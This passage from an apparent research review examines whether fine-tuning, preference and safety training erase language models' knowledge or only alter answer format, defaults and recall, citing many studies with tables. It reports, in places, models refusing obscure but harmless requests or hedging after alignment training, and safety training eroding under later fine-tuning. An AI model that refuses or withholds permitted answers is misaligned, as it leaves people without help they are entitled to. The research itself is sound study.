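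Jiang and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on several tasks in turn and tested them on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a description. Adding the original model's function vector for HellaSwag to the fine-tuned model's activations raised the score by an average of 7.3 points in one setting. In another, subtracting the vector for the most recent training task raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. A function vector specifies a task without containing the answer to any particular question, so the model must have kept some of the skill. But all four models had scored 57.9 or higher before fine-tuning, so part of the loss remained. The gains are also somewhat inflated, because Jiang and colleagues tried adding the original vector at five layers and reported the best result.

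Scores sometimes recovered without any intervention. Llama-2-7B-chat's score for counting objects fell to 67% of its original value after the second training task, then rose to 122% two tasks later. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a sequence of eight tasks, accuracy on an earlier task occasionally dropped to zero and rebounded during training on later ones. Some of the later tasks may have taught related skills, but the models are unlikely to have relearned the earlier tasks from scratch so quickly.

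Worked examples in the prompt often lowered these models' scores, although the account seems to predict that they would help by making the task obvious. After Llama-2-7B-chat was trained on a series of classification tasks, its HellaSwag score without examples fell from 57.9 to 47.4. With five examples, it fell from 59.0 to 24.2, about the score expected from guessing among the four options. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training had distorted how the model infers a task from examples. If so, failure with worked examples is poor evidence that a skill is gone. But this also makes the account hard to refute, since biased inference could explain a failure on any prompt.

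Sun and colleagues tried to guide models back to the old task by giving them the beginning of a correct explanation. Their 7- and 13-billion-parameter models partly recovered when given the first fifth, which did not reveal the answer. Llama-2-13B needed 40% of the explanation to recover fully on two tests of judging sentence pairs, and Qwen2-0.5B needed 80%. Hints that long may have supplied much of the reasoning.

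They also searched for strings of meaningless text to add to the prompt, and these recovered more than 90% of the forgotten answers. However, they ran a separate search for each question, looking for a string that made the model produce the right answer or the start of a correct explanation. When a task has only a few possible labels, such a search might succeed even on a model that had never learned the task.

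### Right knowledge, wrong form

Fine-tuning can also change how a model writes its answer without changing the task it infers. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) trained three chat models with about 4 billion parameters on 9,600 questions and short answers about energy and engineering, and separate copies on the same number about recent biomedical articles. They compared each trained model with its original on five general tests. The table gives averages over the six runs.

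| Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Typical answer length before → after (words) |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | −44.9 | 190 → 20 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | −36.0 | 122 → 54 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | −30.5 | 46 → 23 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | −28.0 | 242 → 42 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | −0.4 | no written answer |

The first four tests require the model to write an answer. For MMLU, Shi and colleagues instead took the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability. If a fine-tuned model gives 4% of its probability to the letter B, 2% each to A, C and D, and the remaining 90% to starting a sentence, this method counts B as its answer, whatever the model would have written. It can therefore detect knowledge that the model no longer presents in the required form.

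The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. After fine-tuning, the models also gave short answers to unrelated requests. When asked to write a letter in all lowercase urging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital letter. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of answers that the grading program could not read rose from 6% to 45%.

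On IFEval, the models' success rate fell by 11 points for instructions about length, but by at least 55 points for instructions that required a particular structure or specific content.

The gap between MMLU and the other tests does not prove that the models kept their abilities, because the tests differ in subject as well as in scoring. Mathematics problems usually require written working, unlike multiple-choice questions about facts. A model that answers such problems in 42 words instead of 242 may have skipped steps it can still perform, or it may have become worse at them. Scoring the same questions both ways would better distinguish these possibilities.

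Harmon and colleagues made a similar comparison by changing only the prompt given to models that had been further pretrained on specialized text. With a chat-style prompt, the models appeared to have forgotten a great deal, largely because many of them replied in code that obscured the answer. They appeared to have forgotten much less when the prompt included worked examples. Examples are less suitable for testing safety or truthfulness, because they can influence the behaviour being tested. Harmon and colleagues suggest using examples that show the required format without containing any relevant knowledge.

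Chance differences between training runs can also change both a model's format and its accuracy. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained the same model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed. Two runs scored about 76% and omitted the requested final answer line in 3% and 10% of cases. The third scored 68.7% and omitted it in 41%. In one comparison between seeds, the model labelled 84.7% of true conclusions true with one seed but 17.3% with the other, because it answered "unknown" instead. A researcher who trained the model only once could easily have mistaken either low result for forgetting.

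Preference tuning can produce the same kind of failure. In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on eight sets of commonsense questions, then on general instructions and preferences, and then tested it on the commonsense questions again. They compared DPO with several related methods. In individual responses, they noticed that some models stated the content of an option instead of choosing it, and some replied "Sorry, I don't know." Models that respond in either way may still have the knowledge needed to answer correctly.

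The drop depended heavily on the method. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 74.2% before the later training, 73.0% after ordinary DPO, 44.5% after KTO, 33.6% after SimPO and 25.3% after R-DPO, a version of DPO that discourages long answers. A model that had forgotten everything and guessed would have scored about 50%, so after SimPO and R-DPO the models must have either given many answers in the wrong form or systematically chosen the wrong option.

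### What a model can do, will do and how it does it

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, set out to measure such changes separately, by dividing a model's behaviour into three groups:

- "Can" covers what the model is able to do with an ideal prompt, such as recalling facts, solving problems and working in several languages.
- "Will" covers what it does by default, including whether it answers or refuses, how much relevant information it gives, and how long and how heavily formatted its answers are.
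- "How" covers the way it carries out instructions, such as keeping to a required format, using tools, staying consistent over a conversation and citing sources.

The same school mathematics problems appear in all three groups. They measure accuracy under "can", willingness to answer a harmless question under "will", and, under "how", whether a program can read the answer when the prompt requires a fixed layout. CapTrack uses 28 existing benchmarks, with about 19,300 test items and 52 measures. Language models judge 14 of the measures, and the results varied little when Thede and colleagues compared ten judges.

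They trained seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 80 billion parameters further on legal or medical material and applied the tests to them. The SFT data contained 60,000 examples, half of them from the specialist field, and the DPO preference data contained 126,000, 40% of them specialist. All seven were already chat models, so the results cover the effects of further training on an aligned model, not the initial fine-tuning of a base model. Each change is a percentage of the original chat model's score.

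A model can change substantially without scoring lower on a knowledge test. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4% and its answers became 4.3% less verbose.

The next table shows how SFT on legal data changed each family of models, averaged over model sizes.

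| Group | Measure | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | stable | −11.3% |
| Will | Relevant information included | −14.1% | −0.9% | −18.5% |
| Will | Verbosity | −35.8% | −3.4% | −39.3% |
| Will | Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3% | −6.9% | −46.5% |
| How | Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.1% | −2.9% |

The losses in knowledge and skills came mainly from mathematics and programming. Multilingual ability fell more, by up to 29.4% in the Llama models. The Gemma models' willingness to attempt tasks with missing information fell by 54.9% because they refused more often. Larger models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones.

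DPO did much less damage than SFT when Thede and colleagues applied it directly to the original chat models, but it still cut multilingual scores by about 9% in some of them and made the Llama models less likely to refuse unsafe requests. To check whether the data explained the difference, they repeated the comparison under matched conditions. DPO's average loss stayed between 2% and 3%, compared with 12.7% for SFT. GRPO's average loss on the medium-sized models was similar to DPO's.

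DPO after SFT reversed some of the damage. In the Llama models, the change in relevant information went from −14.1% to +4.8%, and the change in instruction following from −13.5% to −1.7%. This is consistent with SFT having mostly changed the models' defaults, but it is weaker evidence than a recovery produced by a new prompt, because 126,000 preference examples could also have retaught the models this behavior.

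Replacing the legal data with general instruction data did not reliably reduce forgetting, so narrow subject matter was not the main cause. Two methods that keep the weights closer to their original values reduced forgetting, but the models also learned less about law.

The three groups are harder to separate in practice than in the definitions. A benchmark's fixed prompt only approximates an ideal prompt, so a change in the model's defaults can lower a score in the "can" group. After SFT, for example, the Llama models' reasoning score fell by 8.2%, but their solutions also contained fewer steps. Some changes are not losses of ability. A shorter answer may be better, and refusing a task that lacks essential information can be sensible. Thede and colleagues accept that some of the changes they count are trade-offs that depend on how the model will be used.

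### Losses that remain when the format is right

Some drops persist even when a model answers in the expected form. Shi and colleagues prevented most of the damage in their experiment by training the models to stay close to their own earlier answers to general instructions, which reduced the average loss across the five tests from 28.1 to 2.4 points. But SmolLM3-3B still lost 4.6 points on MMLU after learning the energy and engineering facts. It assigned nearly all its probability to the four answer options, as it had before training, so a change of format cannot explain the drop. The loss varied between training runs, however, and some of it may have been noise.

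Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, tested whether simple corrections to a model's output could undo forgetting. If fine-tuning had only made a model favour certain words, a fixed bonus or penalty for each token should restore its ability to predict ordinary web text. Across 14 pairs of base and derived models, this correction removed less than 10% of the added loss. When Yang also adjusted the temperature, which makes all of a model's predictions more or less confident, the combined correction removed up to 36%. Even a 36% reduction is weak evidence about the cause, because the same correction removed 29% of the loss in a simulation where the damage was random. Models with further pretraining on mathematics had the largest added loss, and the corrections removed almost none of it.

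These results rule out a constant shift as the main cause, but a shift that depends on the prompt could still account for much of the loss. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Models trained on a narrow kind of request, such as writing poems, also learned to follow very different instructions, such as writing a recipe, but did not carry over the style of the training answers. A fixed bonus or penalty could not reverse this change, because it appears on some prompts and not on others.

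The bilingual experiment in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* gives stronger evidence of a deeper loss. By the end of training on English alone, the model got hardly more help from a French passage in predicting the English that followed than a model that had never seen French. The test involved no instructions and required no French output, so a misread task or a change of format cannot explain the result. Some of the multilingual losses in CapTrack could have the same cause, but a model that understood the question and answered in the wrong form would also have lost points.

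Palit and colleagues' simple memory shows why one correction can restore some facts but not others. When recall was lowest, removing the shared shift restored nearly all of set A but barely helped set B. The answers in set B came from the same half as the new ones, and the correction barely helped there because learning the new facts had changed each fact in set B differently.

Like the shared shift, a change in answer format or assumed task should affect most questions of the same kind. It can explain why a model stops answering birthplace questions properly, but not why a model names a city every time and is wrong only about obscure people.

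## Are rare facts lost first?

If fine-tuning makes a model wrong only about obscure people, it may be damaging rare facts before common ones. The argument that it does so has three premises. First, the right answer outscores its rivals by a smaller margin when a fact is rare. Second, rare facts seldom appear in alignment data, so training does little to restore those margins. Third, fine-tuning shifts the scores of many answers at once, which can overturn only a narrow lead.

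### Two facts under the same shift

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If only two answers compete, a lead of m logits gives the leading answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Suppose a base model scores Ottawa 4 logits above Toronto as the capital of Canada, and scores a minor inventor's true birthplace 0.5 logits above a larger town nearby. Suppose fine-tuning then raises each wrong answer by 1 logit.

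| Fact | Lead of the right answer, before → after | Probability of the right answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Canada | 4 → 3 | 98.2% → 95.3% |
| Inventor's birthplace | 0.5 → −0.5 | 62.2% → 37.8% |

If the model always gives its most probable answer, it now gets the birthplace wrong and the capital right. But it would still name the right town in 38% of random samples, and an opposite shift of 1 logit would restore the old answer. By this argument, fine-tuning makes rare facts harder to access but does not erase them.

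A shift in logits can also correct errors. If a right answer trails by 0.5 logits, a shift of 1 in its favour puts it in the lead. Answers about rare facts should therefore change more often in both directions, with a net loss only if more of the shifts favour wrong answers. A test limited to questions the base model answers correctly will miss the gains, because those answers can only get worse.

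The example also assumes that fine-tuning shifts both facts equally. If alignment data mostly concern well-known subjects, fine-tuning might shift common facts more than rare ones, which would partly cancel the advantage of a wide margin.

### Stored facts and recalled facts

Models do recall less about rarer subjects. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50. An automated system checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier against real records. For 16 of the models, the researchers fitted the formula

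quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. This formula explained 60% of the variation in quality. In a simpler linear fit, ten times as many publications raised quality by about 0.08.

Smith and colleagues suggest that a model stores more facts than it has separate directions in its activations, so other facts interfere when it recalls one. Facts that appear often leave a stronger signal, and larger models have less interference. A signal barely above the interference would be a small margin. But Smith and colleagues measured the accuracy of references, not margins, and a model may fail to name an obscure paper because it never stored that paper.

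Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and recall separately. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 models ten questions about each, with eight responses per question. One of the facts was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To test storage, they gave the model the passage leading up to the fact and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about what came next. They counted a fact as stored if most responses to either task were right. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in the original direction (where did Oasis first play?) and two in reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). They counted a fact as recalled only if most responses to each of the four questions were right.

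The table compares facts from the most-viewed 20% of pages with facts from the least-viewed 20%, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. "Thinking" means the model writes intermediate text before it answers.

| | Popular pages | Rarely viewed pages | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

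When it answered without thinking, the model therefore both stored and recalled about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. If it had stored rare facts as often as popular ones, the 60% would have risen only to 63%, so most of the gap comes from recall.

The extra recall from thinking is further evidence that the facts were in the weights. In models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those that had failed the storage test. Recalling these facts required no chain of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored.

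The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring. A fact passes the storage test with one success out of two but needs four out of four to pass the recall test, which magnifies small differences in accuracy per question. If success on each question were independent, pass rates per question of about 96% for popular facts and 89% for rare ones would produce the 21-point gap. The difference on any single question may therefore be much smaller than 21 points.

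Small models store fewer facts than large ones. In Google's open-weight Gemma 3 family, 85% of facts failed the storage test at 1 billion parameters, compared with 23% at 27 billion. A model cannot forget a fact it never learned, so small models may have few rare facts to lose in experiments on forgetting.

These results support the premise that rare facts are harder to recall, but they do not show that rare facts have smaller logit margins or that alignment made them harder to recall. Calderon and colleagues tested finished models without comparing them with their base versions, so the gap between common and rare facts may date from pretraining.

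### Rehearsal and popularity

Rare facts plausibly get little rehearsal during fine-tuning. All of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data contains less than 1% as many tokens as its pretraining data, so most facts that appeared only a few times in pretraining probably never reappear.

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) measured how much rehearsal helps. They used the Gene Ontology, a catalogue that gives each biological term an identifier, such as GO:0005739 for "mitochondrion". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could give the correct identifier for only 43 of 800 sampled terms. They then trained it on 400 of these terms, including 22 of those 43, and tested it after each of 20 passes through the data.

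The model got 24 of the 43 known identifiers wrong at some point during training. The rate of loss was about 90% lower for terms in the training data than for the others (95% confidence interval: 68% to 97%). *How do language models learn facts?* likewise reports that mixing old facts into the training data partly prevented the early collapse in recall and helped the model recover.

Popularity did not significantly predict which identifiers the model lost. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi measured popularity in three ways: how often the term appeared in biomedical articles, how often its identifier appeared in them, and how many genes or proteins researchers had linked to the term. This is weak evidence against the argument that rare facts are lost first.

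With 43 terms, the estimates are very imprecise. A one-standard-deviation increase in an identifier's frequency was associated with a loss rate about two-thirds lower, as expected if rare facts are lost first. But the confidence interval ran from 90% lower to 16% higher, so the data are compatible with a strong protective effect or none. The comparison also included only terms the model already knew, which probably excluded most of the rarest ones.

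### Whether a small margin predicts loss

Experiments by Palit and colleagues give some support to the idea that a shift shared across facts weakens them and makes them easier to lose. When they applied only the shared shift to the old facts in a small transformer, recall collapsed, but less than in the trained model. They explain that the shared shift brought old answers close to being overtaken by competing answers, and changes specific to each fact caused many of them to be overtaken. They did not compare rare and common facts, so whether the facts that were lost were those with small initial margins over competing answers remains untested.

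A general shift can also improve recall. When they fine-tuned the pretrained OLMo 2 model on new facts, its recall of the old ones first rose slightly. They attribute this to training on documents that state facts, which made the model favour possible answers over other continuations. This was enough to make the model give the right answer if that answer already ranked first among the possible ones.

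Even facts that a model knows well may not always be safe from forgetting. When Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S only on facts it didn't know, its accuracy fell by a relative 42% on the questions it had known best and 31% on questions it had answered correctly with only some prompts.

How a model learned something may also affect how much it forgets, apart from how well it currently performs. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, took an OLMo 2 model that had gone through SFT, trained it further on chemistry text, and measured how much its loss rose on 50,000 answers from its SFT data. The loss rose less on answers that the base model had already predicted well. Among answers that the SFT model predicted equally well, it rose only about a quarter as much on those the base model had predicted well as on the others.

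A controlled experiment suggests that early exposure itself causes some of this protection. Feng and colleagues pretrained models with 135 million parameters on data containing different amounts of music text, then trained each model on music until it stopped improving. At that point, all the models predicted music text about equally well. But after fine-tuning on chemistry, the models pretrained on more music text retained more of what they had learned about music.

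If the same applies to facts, a rare fact could be more fragile than a common one with the same margin. However, Feng and colleagues measured the loss on whole passages and answers, not on individual facts. They also studied material that models learned in fine-tuning and then lost in a later stage, whereas alignment mostly threatens facts from pretraining.

### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

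A more direct test is to ask the base and aligned versions of a model the same obscure questions. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, did this while preparing an entry for a competition in which models had to supply facts from memory.

The researchers asked models for the areas of 100 places, using several wordings and 8 to 12 samples for each place. A model scored a point if its most frequent answer was within 5% of the true value, and its reported score is the one from its best wording. The base models completed statements such as "The area of X is", while the instruction-tuned models completed such statements and also answered chat questions. The "ceiling" in the table is the share of places for which the right answer appeared in at least one sample. According to the published table, the tuned models' ceilings come from the chat questions.

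| Model | Base | Tuned, same kind of prompt | Tuned, chat | Ceiling, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.95 → 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.84 → 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 → 0.77 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.87 |

The two Gemma 3 models lost 30 to 40 points with the same kind of prompt, so a switch to chat questions cannot explain their losses. Gemma 2 27B lost only 8 points, though it is as large as the bigger Gemma 3 model. A difference that small may be partly chance on a test of 100 places. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the damage depends on the particular training run and is not inherent in instruction tuning.

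Their full system covered five other kinds of fact, gave the models worked examples, and usually drew 64 to 256 samples per question. They scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and wrong answers. When they changed only the weights, the tuned versions of both Gemma 3 models scored 0.085 lower than the base versions. The loss was 0.016 for Mistral Nemo and zero for Gemma 2 27B.

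Losses also varied with the kind of fact. The next table compares their best chat system for the tuned Gemma 3 27B with their completion system for the base model.

| Fact requested | Base, completion | Tuned, chat | Share of base score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that border a given country | 0.958 | 0.946 | 1% |
| Stock exchanges that list a company | 0.872 | 0.784 | 10% |
| City where a person died | 0.570 | 0.480 | 16% |
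| Winners of an award | 0.338 | 0.271 | 20% |
| Area of a place | 0.820 | 0.617 | 25% |
| Seating capacity of a venue | 0.316 | 0.160 | 49% |

The tuned model kept nearly all its knowledge of national borders but lost half its score on seating capacities. This seems to fit the claim that rare facts are lost first, but the comparison is rough. The two systems used different prompts and methods of choosing an answer, and the largest losses were on exact numbers, which may be easily lost for reasons other than rarity. Khalil and Mourad did not sort the questions within each category by how well known their subjects were.

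#### Does a lower ceiling mean erasure?

Khalil and Mourad interpret the Gemma 3 results as forgetting, because the right answer often appeared in none of the samples. But 8 to 12 samples are too few to show that a fact is gone. If the probability of the right answer falls from 30% to 5%, the chance that it appears at least once in ten samples falls from 97% to 40%. The ceiling would then drop sharply even though the model still gives the right answer one time in twenty.

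Alignment training can also narrow a model's output distribution, so that it gives its most frequent answer more often and other answers less often. This would lower the ceiling without changing which answer is most frequent. Narrowing cannot fully explain Gemma 3 27B's decline, because the accuracy of its most frequent answer also fell, from 0.88 to 0.58. For many places, training must have made a wrong answer the most frequent one. The right answer may still be almost as frequent, as in the birthplace example, or the model may have lost it.

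More samples would help to distinguish these possibilities, but not under some sampling settings. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that common methods discard the least likely tokens before choosing one. An answer below the cut-off will never appear, however many samples a researcher draws.

Comparing a base model with its released instruction-tuned version also cannot show which stage of training caused the loss, because the tuned model has usually gone through several. With the public checkpoints of Olmo 3, a researcher could separate the effects of these stages by choosing facts that the base model knows, sorting them by popularity, and measuring the margin of each after SFT, DPO and RLVR.

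### How DPO and reinforcement learning affect recall

Some later training improves recall of obscure facts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without writing out their reasoning. Their reinforcement learning used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training data, so a model could not improve by memorizing the answers.

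The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly, averaged over the three models. PopQA includes many little-known subjects, and SimpleQA consists of especially hard questions.

| Test | Before | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.9 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 65.2 |
| Natural Questions | 24.8 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| PopQA | 20.5 | 25.8 | 21.2 | 27.1 |
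| SimpleQA | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

Reinforcement learning does not necessarily damage rare knowledge, since it raised recall on PopQA by 6.5 points. It made almost no difference on SimpleQA. Yang and colleagues explain that a model seldom answers such questions correctly during training, which leaves very few successes to reinforce.

They also examined which wrong answers the models corrected. Before reinforcement learning, they sampled 128 answers to each question from Natural Questions. The trained model gave the right answer as its first choice in about 52% of cases where that answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and in about 84% where it had appeared at least 65 times. Reinforcement learning was therefore most likely to correct a wrong answer when the right one was already common among the samples, which is what a shift in the logits would do.

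The trained models also correctly answered 6–13% of the questions for which the right answer had never appeared in 128 samples. Some of these could be better guesses, but they are another reason not to assume a fact has been erased because it doesn't appear in 8 to 12 samples. With 256 samples, the original models could usually produce the answers that reinforcement learning had made easier to recall, which suggests that training mostly improved access to facts they already had.

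The models improved most from training on questions they had seemed unable to answer. Questions they never answered correctly in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, but training on these alone produced about 83% of the improvement from training on all the data. As training continued, the models occasionally answered one correctly, and each correct answer made the next more likely.

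DPO barely changed recall on any of the four tests. But its training pairs were about factual questions, so this does not show how DPO on ordinary preferences or refusals affects rare facts. Ordinary RLHF also differs from the study's reinforcement learning, because its reward model may score a cautious or pleasant answer higher than a correct one. All three models had gone through alignment training before the experiment, so the gains may include recall that earlier stages had suppressed. The study did not compare the results with the original base models.

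### Refusals and hedging

An aligned model may also withhold the answer to an obscure question by saying it does not know or by replying vaguely.

Suppose a base model answers 40 of 100 obscure questions correctly and 60 incorrectly. Its aligned version declines half the questions in each group, which leaves 20 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Accuracy has halved, from 40% to 20%, but the model is still right on 40% of the questions it attempts. Asking it for a best guess on the 50 it declined would show whether it can still give the other 20 correct answers.

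An instruction alone can suppress much of a model's recall. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), six models scored an F1 of 0.035 when the prompt told them to answer only from supplied facts and then stated that no facts were available. With a more permissive prompt, they scored 0.299 on the same questions. The weights were identical, so the strict prompt must have stopped the models from giving answers they could produce. Alignment training could teach a similar habit, but this experiment involved no training.

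Badhe and colleagues claim in their survey that RLHF teaches models to hedge or abstain on obscure questions to avoid a penalty for being wrong, to settle into a generic style that leaves out rare details, and to extend safety refusals to obscure but harmless requests. For hedging and generic style, they cite Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant and a 2024 study of how RLHF affects generalization and diversity. For the spread of refusals, they cite Lin and colleagues' work on the alignment tax and a 2023 paper on instruction tuning with GPT-4. These works are about alignment training in general, not rare facts, so the survey's claims are plausible hypotheses that still need testing on obscure questions.

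Refusals are unlikely to explain the recall gap that Calderon and colleagues found between popular and rare facts. Their graders classified refusals separately from wrong answers. The accuracy figures exclude refusals, partial answers and responses that the graders could not verify, which together made up less than 5% of the total.

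## Experiments with preference and safety training

Much of the research on forgetting uses models trained on mathematics, science or invented facts. Fewer experiments use preference or refusal data, the kind used in alignment fine-tuning. Their results range from severe damage to none, depending on the training data, the method and the skill tested.

### Rising reward, falling skills

Lin and colleagues tracked the skills a model already had during preference training. They fine-tuned a small base model, OpenLLaMA-3B, on ChatGPT conversations and then trained it to be more helpful and harmless. Their main method was rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model selects the best one, and the model trains on the selected answers before the next round. They later repeated the experiments with DPO and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO,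 and on the larger Mistral-7B.

The tests covered common-sense and exam questions, reading comprehension, and translation from French to English. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling. Scores on the common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so running only those tests early in training would have shown an improvement. Lin and colleagues used each model's SFT version as the baseline, so their results exclude any damage from SFT.

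They tried several remedies, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights and training fewer parameters. These reduced the forgetting but also the reward. The best compromise was usually to average the weights from before and after preference training:

θ_avg = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ

where θ₀ is the model before preference training, θ the model after it, and α a number between 0 and 1. On two of three benchmarks, averaging also beat replaying pretraining text. It does not show that the trained model had kept its skills, though, because averaging puts back part of the original weights.

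Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, studied how safety training affects what a model learned in earlier fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and three GPT-2 models on data in which half the examples were unsafe. The rest included safe answers, reading-comprehension questions and general instructions. They then trained the models on safe examples alone and measured how far each model's output drifted from the wording it had learned in the first round.

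LLaMA-7B forgot some of every type of example, including the harmless tasks, but it forgot the unsafe examples most. The smallest GPT-2 model forgot all types about equally. The difference also disappeared when the safety examples covered another type of harm, so the extra forgetting seems to depend on new answers directly contradicting old ones. When unsafe fine-tuning resumed, the models recalled the unsafe material almost immediately, which suggests that it had become inaccessible rather than been erased. This may not apply to the harmless tasks, since no safety example contradicted them.

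### Training on refusals alone

In their gradient experiments, Sun, Zhang and colleagues also tested how well a model answers factual questions after training in which every target answer is a refusal. In their DPO data, the preferred answer was a refusal and the rejected answer was the most unsafe one available. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained without any method for protecting older skills. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four answer options.

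| Training | SimpleQA | MMLU | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 1.9 | 71.1 | 22.9 | 67.3 |
| SFT | 0.7 | 70.0 | 24.6 | 57.1 |
| DPO | 0.3 | 66.2 | 23.6 | 41.2 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.3 | 69.0 | 26.9 | 43.3 |
| SFT, then DPO, both with LoRA | 0.1 | 61.2 | 10.3 | 16.8 |

DPO removed 87% of the model's correct answers on SimpleQA, where it has to supply a fact, but only 7% on MMLU, where it picks from a list. DPO did more damage than SFT, whereas CapTrack found the reverse with legal and medical data. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO did less damage than SFT, so which method does more damage depends on the model as well as the data.

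The model in the last row often failed to give a usable answer. It was trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small matrix that is added to them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate a hundred times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. Guessing on GPQA would give 25%, which is about what the model scored before training. If it was still guessing when it scored 10.3%, it gave a usable answer to only about two questions in five. The other responses were probably refusals or had broken formatting.

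With 10,000 general answers mixed into the SFT data, the model scored 3.5 on SimpleQA, up from 1.9 before safety training. As with the gradient correction based on school mathematics problems, the model probably became more likely to attempt an answer. If so, even the original model had stored some facts that it did not give in its answers. However, resistance to attempts to bypass the safeguards was 71%, compared with 97% after training on refusals alone.

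### The safety tax on reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave several reasoning models safety training and measured how it affected their reasoning. Their main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen instruct model on worked solutions. Huang and colleagues updated all its weights in five passes through 1,000 safety examples.

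The experiment compared two kinds of training examples. In DirectRefusal, the chain of thought is always "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length about the request before it refuses. The last column of the table below gives the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer, according to an automatic classifier. The other columns give accuracy in percent.

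| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal reduced harmful answers by 59.6 percentage points, but it also lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points. Training on SafeChain reduced harmful answers by 29.6 points and average accuracy by 7.1 points. (Huang and colleagues report 29.6 in their table but 29.1 in their text.) Forgetting occurred in both directions, since reasoning training had already undone much of the model's earlier safety training.

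SafeChain's effect on accuracy is less certain than the average drop suggests. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems but counts for a third of the average. The model solved three fewer of them after SafeChain, which accounts for almost half the drop. With another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by only one point. With a third, LIMO, it lowered accuracy by eight points without reducing harmful answers, which rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

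The Qwen model solved 5 AIME problems before reasoning training, 12 after it and 4 after DirectRefusal, so most of the loss was in reasoning learned after pretraining, not in pretrained knowledge. But after DirectRefusal the model also answered only 244 MATH500 problems correctly, compared with 326 before reasoning training, so it had also lost the use of some ability that predated that training. GPQA also depends on scientific facts, most of which presumably come from pretraining, although it is unclear from a low score whether the facts or the reasoning failed.

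### A lost skill or a lost habit?

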